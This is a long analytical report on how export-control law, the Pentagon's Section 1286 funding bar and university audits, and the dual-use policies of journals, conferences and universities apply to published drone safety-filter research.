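Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or green card holders, wherever they were born.

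John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking the equivalent military rules. Roth worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, which use electricity to change the airflow over a wing. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data, and took some of the data on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. Students did much of the work, but unlike ordinary university research, the project had a military contract that limited who could see the data.

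### Restricted buyers and uses

Exporting even an unlisted drone may require a licence, depending on the buyer. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that the department considers a security risk, and exporters usually need a licence to send them anything subject to its regulations, even an ordinary propeller. The list includes all Seven Sons of National Defence.

Published information is not subject to the regulations, so a student at Beihang can legally download the Guardrails paper. An American engineer who emails that student an unpublished company manual on tuning the filter may need a licence, even if the manual is for a drone that flies for only ten minutes.

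Other rules depend on how an item will be used. For China, the military end-use rule requires a licence for a further list of goods, including some navigation equipment, if the exporter knows they are for a military user or purpose. Military users include the armed forces and companies whose work supports military items. A separate rule covers any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows it will go into a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in China or certain other countries. A short-range laboratory quadrotor is far below that range, but a filter sold for a long-range Chinese drone could need a licence under this rule alone.

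These rules depend heavily on what the exporter knows. An exporter who ignores obvious warning signs can still be liable, but a buyer who looks civilian and gives a plausible explanation can deceive an honest exporter.

### Europe's narrower research exemption

The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 exempts technology and software in the public domain, which it defines much as US law defines published information. Its research exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective" (quoted by SIPRI).

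Most drone safety research has a practical aim. EU guidance suggests judging a project by its technology readiness level, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven system in use). SIPRI reports that levels 1 and 2 are exempt in most cases. A theorem about barrier functions would fall within those two levels. The Zhejiang flights through a real forest would rate about 5 or 6, so the research exemption probably wouldn't have covered them if a European laboratory had done the work. In most cases the work still wouldn't have needed a licence, because the drone was small and the team published its method.

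A paper may need an export licence before it is published. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed one to send a bird flu paper to a foreign journal, because the work had a practical aim and was not yet public. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case did not settle whether such papers need a licence. Few drone papers contain technology on export control lists, but one that did could raise the same question.

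SIPRI argues that "dual-use by design" funding makes these exemptions even harder to apply. A project at level 2 may be far from any product but still have a military application in its plan from the start, so it is unclear whether it counts as "basic" research. SIPRI wants governments to settle this in new guidance.

Export officers call an item dual-use if it appears on a control list or has a restricted use, whereas a funding agency may use the term for any project aimed at both civilian and military markets. Whether a grant is for dual-use or purely civilian work therefore doesn't determine whether export controls apply to the results.

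The funding also brings in people who know little about export law. SIPRI points out that licensing officials have more trouble finding and advising spin-off companies than universities, and that agencies used to funding civilian research often include no export questions in their application forms. It suggests that these agencies could make some grants conditional on the recipient having a compliance programme. In *The Militarization of Technology*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) connect the same trend to a wider range of companies and institutes taking part, directly or indirectly, in making military equipment.

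More rules may not help if researchers don't follow the existing ones. Héau (2025), also of SIPRI, says that governments have struggled to apply export controls in universities and that adding research security requirements could make this harder. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation and planned to consult universities, among others.

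The regulation also has a rule on unlisted items for military use, but it applies only to destinations under an arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China is a 1989 declaration by its leaders, which is not the kind of legal act the regulation names. Whether the rule applies to China is therefore open to dispute.

### One laboratory, five steps

Suppose a university builds a safety filter for a quadrotor that can fly for 20 minutes. No sponsor can block publication, and the project uses no military data. The laboratory publishes a paper, releases its code, trains a visiting student from China, ships one drone to a partner there, and advises a Chinese company that makes delivery drones.

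| Step | Under US law | Under EU law | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the paper | Normally free | Normally free | Limits on publication; military or listed technology |
| Release the code | Free if anyone can download it | Free if anyone can download it | Whether the laboratory holds part of it back |
| Train the student | Normally free for publishable research; otherwise may be a deemed export | Normally free; may count as controlled technical assistance | Unpublished controlled information; the student's citizenship (US); known military use (EU) |
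| Ship the drone | May need a licence | May need a licence | Endurance, sensors, recipient and use |
| Advise the company | May need a licence | May need a licence | Whether the advice goes beyond published work; what the company makes |

Publishing the paper and the code is straightforward unless the laboratory releases only a basic version of the code and keeps the trained network and flight logs for a commercial partner. The files it keeps are unpublished, and they are not fundamental research because the laboratory never meant to publish them. They would need a licence if they were on a control list or if the recipient or use was restricted.

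While in the United States, the student can learn anything the laboratory is free to publish. The risk comes from exposure to other items in the laboratory, such as a restricted infrared camera and its open technical manual on the next bench. If the student still works for a university on the Entity List, the laboratory should also check whether sharing unpublished material with the student amounts to passing it to that employer.

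European law has no general deemed-export rule. It controls technical assistance, including training, to people from outside the EU who are there temporarily, but only if the assistance concerns a listed item and a restricted use, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country. Public information and basic research are exempt. Both US and EU law treat it as an export when a foreign student flies home with unpublished controlled files on a laptop.

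Neither the US nor Europe exempts hardware from export controls because it is for research. This drone can fly for 20 minutes, which puts it outside the main control-list entry for drones, but a good infrared camera or motion sensor on board may be listed separately. A US laboratory must also check the Entity List. A shipment to Beihang, which is on the list, would need a licence, while the same shipment to an unlisted civilian university might not.

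Advising the company is the step researchers most easily overlook, because it may be only a phone call. Explaining the published paper is normally unrestricted. Tuning the filter for the company's own aircraft produces private know-how, so the laboratory has to check whether that know-how is on a control list and whether the company supplies the armed forces. If the aircraft is military, US law treats the help as a defence service, which can need a licence even when the engineer uses only public information.

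### The Section 1286 list

Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act requires the Pentagon to list risky foreign institutions. The current version, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026. It names about 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026).

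The list includes all Seven Sons, many military academies and the Moscow Aviation Institute, whose researchers have worked with Chinese defence laboratories on drone formations. At Tsinghua University, it covers only the centre for international security and strategy. It covers other universities in full, including Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan, which Times Higher Education describes as recent additions.

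Zhejiang University is not on the list, so a US laboratory with Pentagon funding could work with its forest-flight team without violating the bar. The laboratory could not do similar work with an aerospace group at Shanghai Jiao Tong. The US Navy and Army helped fund the 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, which had co-authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. Both universities are now listed.

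From fiscal 2026, the Pentagon cannot fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or equipment from one, and it says the prohibition extends to the institutions' employees. It also warns that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution could hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal money. These limits apply to the kind of open research that export law does not restrict.

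The statute started a year earlier and looks narrower. LegiList's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* summarises Section 238 of the fiscal 2025 act as barring grants and contracts "for the specific purpose" of fundamental research with certain foreign academic institutions. The Pentagon can waive the bar case by case when that serves national security, and should tell Congress within 30 days of the award, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *FY25 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

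Suppose a professor has a Navy grant for drone swarms and separately writes an unfunded paper on crop monitoring with a colleague at Beihang. The paper falls outside the narrow wording because the Navy didn't pay for it, but under the Pentagon's warning it might still count against the professor's next application. A cautious university will probably advise against such a paper, so the rule can deter research that it doesn't forbid.

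### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 US universities to identify their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes. The original institutes taught Chinese language and culture with backing from Beijing, and most of those in the United States have closed. The universities had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, end problematic partnerships, and report within two weeks. Their eligibility for future federal research money was at stake.

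The order didn't name the institutions, but an official gave the names to the press. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* lists MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin, where part of the original shielding research took place. Carnegie Mellon and Caltech are not on the list, although both do a lot of robotics research and have had military funding. Drake and Bryant, which are much smaller, are included. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* notes that the Pentagon gave no reason for its choices.

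According to Physics World, a university would find it hard to refuse because the money at risk came from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and losing it could close whole research groups. All three agencies have funded research on safe drone control.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped develop the first version of the list and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). She also worried that universities would be held responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

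Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, took the other side, saying in a statement that universities that repeatedly ignore basic security guidelines should face "real consequences" (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). His argument is strongest for universities that knew a partner was listed and kept working with it. He doesn't answer Spreitzer's point about older partnerships, and the Pentagon has not published evidence that would let outsiders distinguish the two kinds of case.

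In *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) advised universities to identify the legal authority behind the order, since a directive and a grant condition may impose different duties. They also recommended sorting foreign ties by risk and recording the reasons for keeping the safer ones, rather than ending ties automatically.

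By October the Pentagon was reporting that all 30 audited universities had "fully mitigated" their identified relationships with listed institutions, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", and seven universities, including Texas, Penn State and Virginia Tech, received praise for doing more than required.

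That is fewer than three actions per university on average, and some were precautionary steps against institutions that weren't on the list. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) adds that some of the relationships had not yet ended. An "action" could range from closing a joint laboratory to cancelling an unused exchange agreement. The Pentagon's account doesn't break the total down by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the actions concerned drones.

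### What Congress may change

Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act extended the funding bar for one year, the American Institute of Physics reported. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, so the bar needs another extension or a permanent law to cover the new year's money, though the Pentagon can normally still commit fiscal 2026 research money in fiscal 2027.

Congress considered much stricter rules in 2025. Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent ties to certain institutions in adversary countries. Another proposal would have barred any university doing Pentagon-funded research from contracts with such countries or entities, starting in 2027. AIP reports that negotiators also dropped a three-year ban on lead investigators working with foreign entities of concern.

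Two university associations had lobbied against the SAFE Research Act. In a letter that AIP quotes, they argued that the Pentagon's project-by-project reviews let Americans learn from fields in which China is ahead, and that agencies were losing the staff who run research security. The associations have an interest in keeping their members funded, but their point about staff is practical, because a broad ban needs people to answer questions and process waivers.

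The next defence bill could make the system permanent. According to AAU, Section 220 of the Senate committee's version would replace several overlapping research security laws with a single programme. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a text that only the Senate committee had approved.

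### Other countries' choices

Britain vets most foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, including aerospace engineering, before their research starts. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, they need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. Each certificate covers a particular course or project at one institution, so a student cleared to study battery life may need a new one to work on guidance. The certificate doesn't replace an export licence.

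Canada restricts research grants based on both the topic and the partner. Since May 2024, its federal research funders have refused grants for work that advances a listed sensitive technology if anyone on the project is affiliated with, or supported by, one of about 100 named institutions. The technology list includes robotics and autonomous systems. A Canadian drone project with a named Chinese military university would therefore lose its grant, but a project with the same university on an unlisted subject would not. The Pentagon's bar applies regardless of subject, though the Pentagon already chooses the research it funds for its relevance to defence.

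The Netherlands has relied mainly on guidelines and a national advice desk for universities. In 2025 its government consulted the public on a draft law to screen people who want access to sensitive knowledge. The law would bring the Dutch system closer to Britain's.

Australia tightened its export law in 2024, adding an offence similar to the US deemed export rule, with exemptions for many allied countries and for fundamental research. The government can also act against whole partnerships. Times Higher Education reports that the foreign minister closed a joint science college run by the Australian National University and Shandong University, citing national security. The college had opened in 2022 with 61 students and had room for 1,200. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether current students could finish their degrees.

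### Do the rules work, and at what cost?

There is fairly good evidence that pressure on universities changes whom they work with. Thirty universities reviewed their ties within weeks, and Spreitzer says many others had already withdrawn from listed partners. The effect on published research is harder to see, since Stoff and colleagues found only a modest drop in joint papers by 2024.

A fall in joint papers also wouldn't prove that the flow of useful knowledge to the Chinese armed forces had shrunk. Less collaboration probably makes little difference to the spread of a published safety filter. The equations are free to read, export law deliberately leaves them unrestricted, and the Zhejiang team's work shows that Chinese laboratories can build on them without American help. The rules have more to protect in hardware and in unpublished work, such as the changes that made Guardrails fit a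 fighter jet. Tracking particular methods or components before and after a partnership ended would provide better evidence than counting terminated partnerships.

The restrictions also disadvantage a wider group. Philip Altbach of Boston College, who studies universities, argued in Times Higher Education for keeping research ties with China and verifying them, because Chinese research is improving and Americans have more to gain from it. This is a good argument in robotics, where a US group that can't work with a leading Chinese laboratory learns of its results no earlier than everybody else. The argument is weaker when the partner designs missiles, since some of what the American side learns may not justify the knowledge it shares.

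The Section 1286 bar depends on institutions, and US citizens of Chinese descent need no deemed-export licence. Even so, investigations have sometimes left researchers of Chinese origin worried that their ancestry will draw suspicion. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, focused heavily on university researchers and their undisclosed foreign ties. The department ended it in 2022 after several prosecutions collapsed.

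Around that time, Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. The sample wasn't random, and worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even much lower shares would be a serious problem for a field that recruits as heavily from China as robotics does. Researchers who leave for China also take unpublished know-how that export controls are meant to keep in the US, and knowledge in people's memories is very hard to control through licensing.

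## What journals, conferences and universities ask of authors

Export law does not restrict the publication of most drone safety papers, but editors, conference chairs and authors' universities can still ask for more than the law requires.

### How *Drones* dropped its ban

*Drones*, MDPI's open-access journal, used to refuse any paper that dealt with military uses or explicitly mentioned a military organisation. According to its editorial office's *Aims and Scope Update*, it now considers such papers if they comply with MDPI's dual-use policy. The office presented the change as a response to advancing technology. MDPI charges authors 2,600 Swiss francs for each paper in the journal, so a wider scope can also bring in more money.

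The journal has published 28 papers in a collection called *Drones for Security and Defense Applications*. The collection's eight guest editors, González-Aguilera, Rodríguez-Gonzálvez and colleagues, include a swarm specialist at Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and a guidance specialist at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Some of the papers use reinforcement learning for air combat or evading missiles. Another, on swarms that recover from attacks on their communications, opens by mentioning disaster response, environmental monitoring and agriculture.

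Authors submitting a military paper must determine whether it involves dual-use items, for which the editors refer them to the EU's control list, and explain any concerns in their cover letter. They also add a standard statement to the paper, filling in the field, the benefits and the dual-use potential. Its fixed wording includes an assurance that the research poses no threat to public health or national security. If the journal accepts the paper, the authors need an approval document from their institution's review board or their funder. If they can't get one, an institution can sign or stamp the standard statement instead. The editors can consult outside experts and reject a paper that doesn't meet the requirements.

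These checks are weaker than they look. Every author gives the same assurance, so readers learn very little from it. An armed force that funded work on a better strike drone can also be the one that approves the paper, and it is unlikely to object to military use. MDPI's *Research and Publication Ethics* requires the public benefits of such research to outweigh its risks, but doesn't explain how editors should compare them.

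González-Aguilera and colleagues suggest precautions such as using dummy data and publishing only some of the results. These precautions are in tension with MDPI's general rules, which require enough detail for other researchers to replicate the work.

### Springer Nature and IEEE

Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* covers papers with information that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Editors can send such a paper to reviewers who assess only that risk. Editors decline the paper if the risk outweighs the benefit, which Springer expects to find "only very rarely". Where dual-use research is regulated, authors must disclose whether the regulations cover their study and, if so, who approved it. Springer's examples are biological, nuclear and chemical threats. MDPI lists the same three and adds research with a military purpose.

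IEEE, an engineering society, sponsors the main robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS. Its *Submission Policies* for conferences make authors responsible for keeping export-controlled information out of their papers. IEEE also applies sanctions law, so it can't offer peer review to authors in North Korea, for example. These policies don't include a request for a dual-use statement. Authors don't have to tell IEEE who might use their safety filter if it is not export-controlled and they are not under sanctions.

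### The NeurIPS rule on weapons

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, refuses research whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" in its *Main Track Handbook*. A paper on winning air combat would probably fail this test, and one on flying through a forest would pass. A filter built for a strike drone is harder to judge. It makes the weapon more lethal if more drones reach their targets, but its authors could say that their primary goal was to prevent crashes, and this safety wording could plausibly sway a reviewer.

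NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that covers ethics and effects on society. It doesn't require a section on broader impacts, and it tells reviewers that a "no" answer to some of the questions is usually not a reason to reject a paper. If a reviewer flags an ethical problem, a separate committee comments on it. The committee can't reject the paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases.

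If a paper is accepted, its authors must disclose who supported the work during the 36 months before submission and any competing financial interests. Submissions are anonymous and leave out acknowledgements, so reviewers usually judge a paper without knowing whether an armed force paid for it.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required an impact statement from all authors in 2024. It also supplied a stock sentence for authors who thought they had nothing to highlight.

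### The sanctions error of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that barred people representing sanctioned entities from the conference's services, including peer review and publication. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* found that researchers were unsure how far the rule would also stop people at sanctioned institutions from editing and reviewing.

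Baptista of Reuters reported that China's largest federation for technology professionals began a boycott and that NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) said on its website that it had linked to a US government tool covering far more restrictions than the law required it to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, apologised, and said its corrected policy matched those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery.

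The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* reported in April 2026 that, despite the apology, CAST, an influential Chinese science organisation, still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. This gives Chinese researchers a career reason to publish elsewhere, whatever their subject.

A rule based on authors' employers is also a poor way to keep out weapons research, because it would exclude a crop-monitoring paper from a sanctioned institution but admit a targeting paper from one that isn't on any list.

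### Would the Zhejiang authors have needed a statement?

Zhang and colleagues named only civilian uses for their forest-flying drone. Most of these rules depend on the authors' stated purpose or on a list of especially dangerous subjects, so the paper probably would not have needed a dual-use statement.

| Venue | When authors must address dual use | The Zhejiang paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Drones* | The work has a military purpose or application, or could pose a significant threat | Probably no statement |
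| Springer Nature | Dual-use research regulations cover the study | Almost certainly no statement |
| IEEE conferences | No statement, but authors must keep out export-controlled information | No statement |
| NeurIPS | All authors complete a checklist that covers harm to society | No separate statement |

If an editor had asked for a statement anyway, a useful one would have included three points. The drone crossed a forest without a map at up to 7.5 metres per second. An armed force could use the same method to get a scout or an explosive charge through trees. The software doesn't recognise or choose targets.

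It should also have covered whether Differential Robotics, the company where all the authors list an address, sells to armed forces or arms makers. Readers would want to know this, and the authors could have answered in one sentence. The *Drones* template has no field for this information.

NeurIPS and MDPI both accept papers that authors have already posted online as preprints. Even a strict editor might therefore be too late, because rejecting such a paper denies its authors a publication but doesn't make the method secret.

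### Civil clauses in Germany

German universities with civil clauses, which are commitments to peaceful research, can ask about the purpose of research before it starts. The University of Bremen adopted the first such clause in 1986. Its academic senate rejected research with military uses or aims and called on university members to turn down topics and money that could serve armament. Some other clauses state only a general commitment to peace.

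Bremen's wording is hard to apply to drone safety, because almost any method for avoiding obstacles "could" serve an armed force. Rüdiger Ehlers, who wrote the original shielding paper with five others, worked at Bremen with German government support, while his co-authors in Texas had US military funding. His part was unproblematic if the clause covers only the university's own money and aims, but if it covers any method with a possible military use, it would rule out much of control engineering.

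Politicians have put pressure on civil clauses since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the federal research ministry questioned the strict separation of civilian and military research. The same year, Bavaria banned the clauses and required its universities to cooperate with the armed forces when national security called for it. The Bavarian court ruling of March 2026 upheld the ban but not the requirement to cooperate. Bavarian universities therefore can't ban military research in general, but they can still decline particular projects.

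### Carnegie Mellon's rule on publication

Carnegie Mellon University focuses more on whether researchers can publish their work than on what the work is for. Widder and colleagues cite a 1988 policy under which researchers must, by default, be free to publish military-funded work. The university allows restricted work in "semi-autonomous units" outside its academic departments, and allows it inside a department only by exception.

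This rule protects students, who need publications to find jobs, and helps keep the work within the export exemption for fundamental research. But it can lead to the opposite decision from a civil clause. A department could use Pentagon money to build a filter for an armed drone, provided it could publish the results. It would need an exception for a harmless weather project that the Pentagon wanted kept secret.

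### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a joint research centre with the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the centre's stated goal of "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Dozens of AI researchers from about 30 countries threatened to stop working with anyone at KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

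The president gave that promise, and the organisers called off the boycott in April. KAIST did not have to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. The boycott led to a public limit on one type of weapon, with no outside inspection to check that KAIST kept to it.

The promise would not have stopped research on collision avoidance, which doesn't involve choosing targets. Beck and colleagues campaign against autonomous weapons but call military navigation and automatic take-off and landing less controversial. They want universities to publish clear policies on which AI technology they will and won't develop.

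Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, suggested looking at the funder when a project's ethics are in doubt. He told Times Higher Education that work with military backers gets "sucked into that world" (*Will university researchers create ‘killer robots’?*, 2018).

Hyo-sang Shin of Cranfield University, who had worked on an EU-funded military drone swarm, thought regulation would be more effective than boycotts. He accepted that his swarm might one day become part of an autonomous weapon, and said he would probably work on weapons himself if this reduced the danger to troops or civilians. The KAIST case suggests that a boycott can get a quick response from a university that depends on foreign colleagues, but it would probably have less effect on a military laboratory that has few.

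### Would military AI close down open research?

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) are as worried about restrictions on science as about the weapons. They argue that autonomous weapons make wars politically easier to start because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. They also argue that, as armed forces come to depend on these weapons, governments will treat machine learning and robotics as critical defence technologies. Governments may then censor papers, limit researchers' travel and steer university funding towards military topics, as some did with nuclear science.

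Simmons-Edler and colleagues think such restrictions would also fail to stop the weapons from spreading. Machine-learning methods and code are already available worldwide, and many engineers can adapt them. Drones don't need rare chips either. The US company Shield AI lists a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second for its V-Bat drone, while the US export threshold they cite was 4,800 trillion.

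They would rather protect military datasets and trained weapon models. They also want universities to oversee military funding as carefully as many already oversee industry funding, with ethics training and clear rules on acceptable projects, but don't ask them to refuse the money.

The argument that methods are already available is convincing for barrier functions, which have a large public literature, but weaker for new results, which nobody outside the laboratory has until they are shared. Publication can also speed up imitation even when the science is old, as Ben Katz found when copies of his robot's motor units went on sale.

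Their prediction about restrictions has partly come true. The United States has restricted Pentagon-funded research with listed foreign institutions, and NeurIPS briefly adopted a sanctions rule that was too broad. These measures limited who could take part in research but did not involve a government censoring a drone safety paper.

### What stricter rules would cost

Biologists have more experience with limiting publication. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key methods out of two papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Officials struggled to find a practical way to share those details with scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both papers in full.

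Publishers and editors are still working out how to handle risky papers. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a September 2025 meeting where they discussed author declarations and other ways to handle such papers in the life sciences. A preprint publisher took part, which matters because preprints appear before journal review.

In biology, unlike in drone research, US rules can single out particular pathogens and types of experiment, and institutions can review a project before the work begins. A list of dangerous control equations for drones would cover cars and factory robots too. A dangerous virus could also cause a pandemic, while one safety filter makes a smaller difference to existing weapons.

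**Funding and affiliation disclosure** would have the fewest drawbacks, since it wouldn't hinder replication or reduce civilian safety. Journals could require the full name of each laboratory in its original language, every funder and any company that employs an author. This would make it harder to hide a defence laboratory behind a neutral English name, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from using the published method. The main risk is that reviewers would hold an employer's reputation against a harmless paper, so editors could follow NeurIPS and collect the information after acceptance.

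**Military-use statements** would make authors think about foreseeable uses before publishing, much as declarations do in biology, but would prevent little on their own. Specific questions would help more than a template: whether an armed force requested the work, whether one has tested it, and what an engineer would have to change to put it in a weapon. The statements wouldn't make the work harder to replicate, but authors who answered candidly might face more trouble than those who mentioned only search and rescue.

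**Delayed code release** could slow groups that can run software but can't rebuild it from a paper. NeurIPS already says models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. A delay would do little to stop other engineers from rebuilding the Zhejiang filter, because its formulas are in the paper, but the trained network would take longer to reproduce.

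Restricting access to code and trained networks would make replication much harder. Zhang and colleagues did not report a test of their filter without the safety reward, and another laboratory could run that test much more easily with their code and trained networks. Companies that build rescue drones would also have to wait, and might keep using less reliable software in the meantime. If a US laboratory shared its code only with approved users, the code would no longer legally count as public, so the laboratory might have to check export rules for each foreign user.

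**Refusal** has precedents in the old *Drones* policy and in MDPI's ban on studies funded by the tobacco industry. It would deny weapons researchers the prestige of a leading venue but probably wouldn't stop their work, since Chinese aeronautics journals already publish papers on drone strikes and air combat.

A ban on all military funding would also have excluded the original shielding paper, which civilian researchers have since built on, and the Guardrails flight tests, whose results could help make civilian aircraft safer. NeurIPS avoids most of that loss by refusing only work whose main goal is a deadlier weapon, but its reviewers must rely largely on the authors' stated goal.
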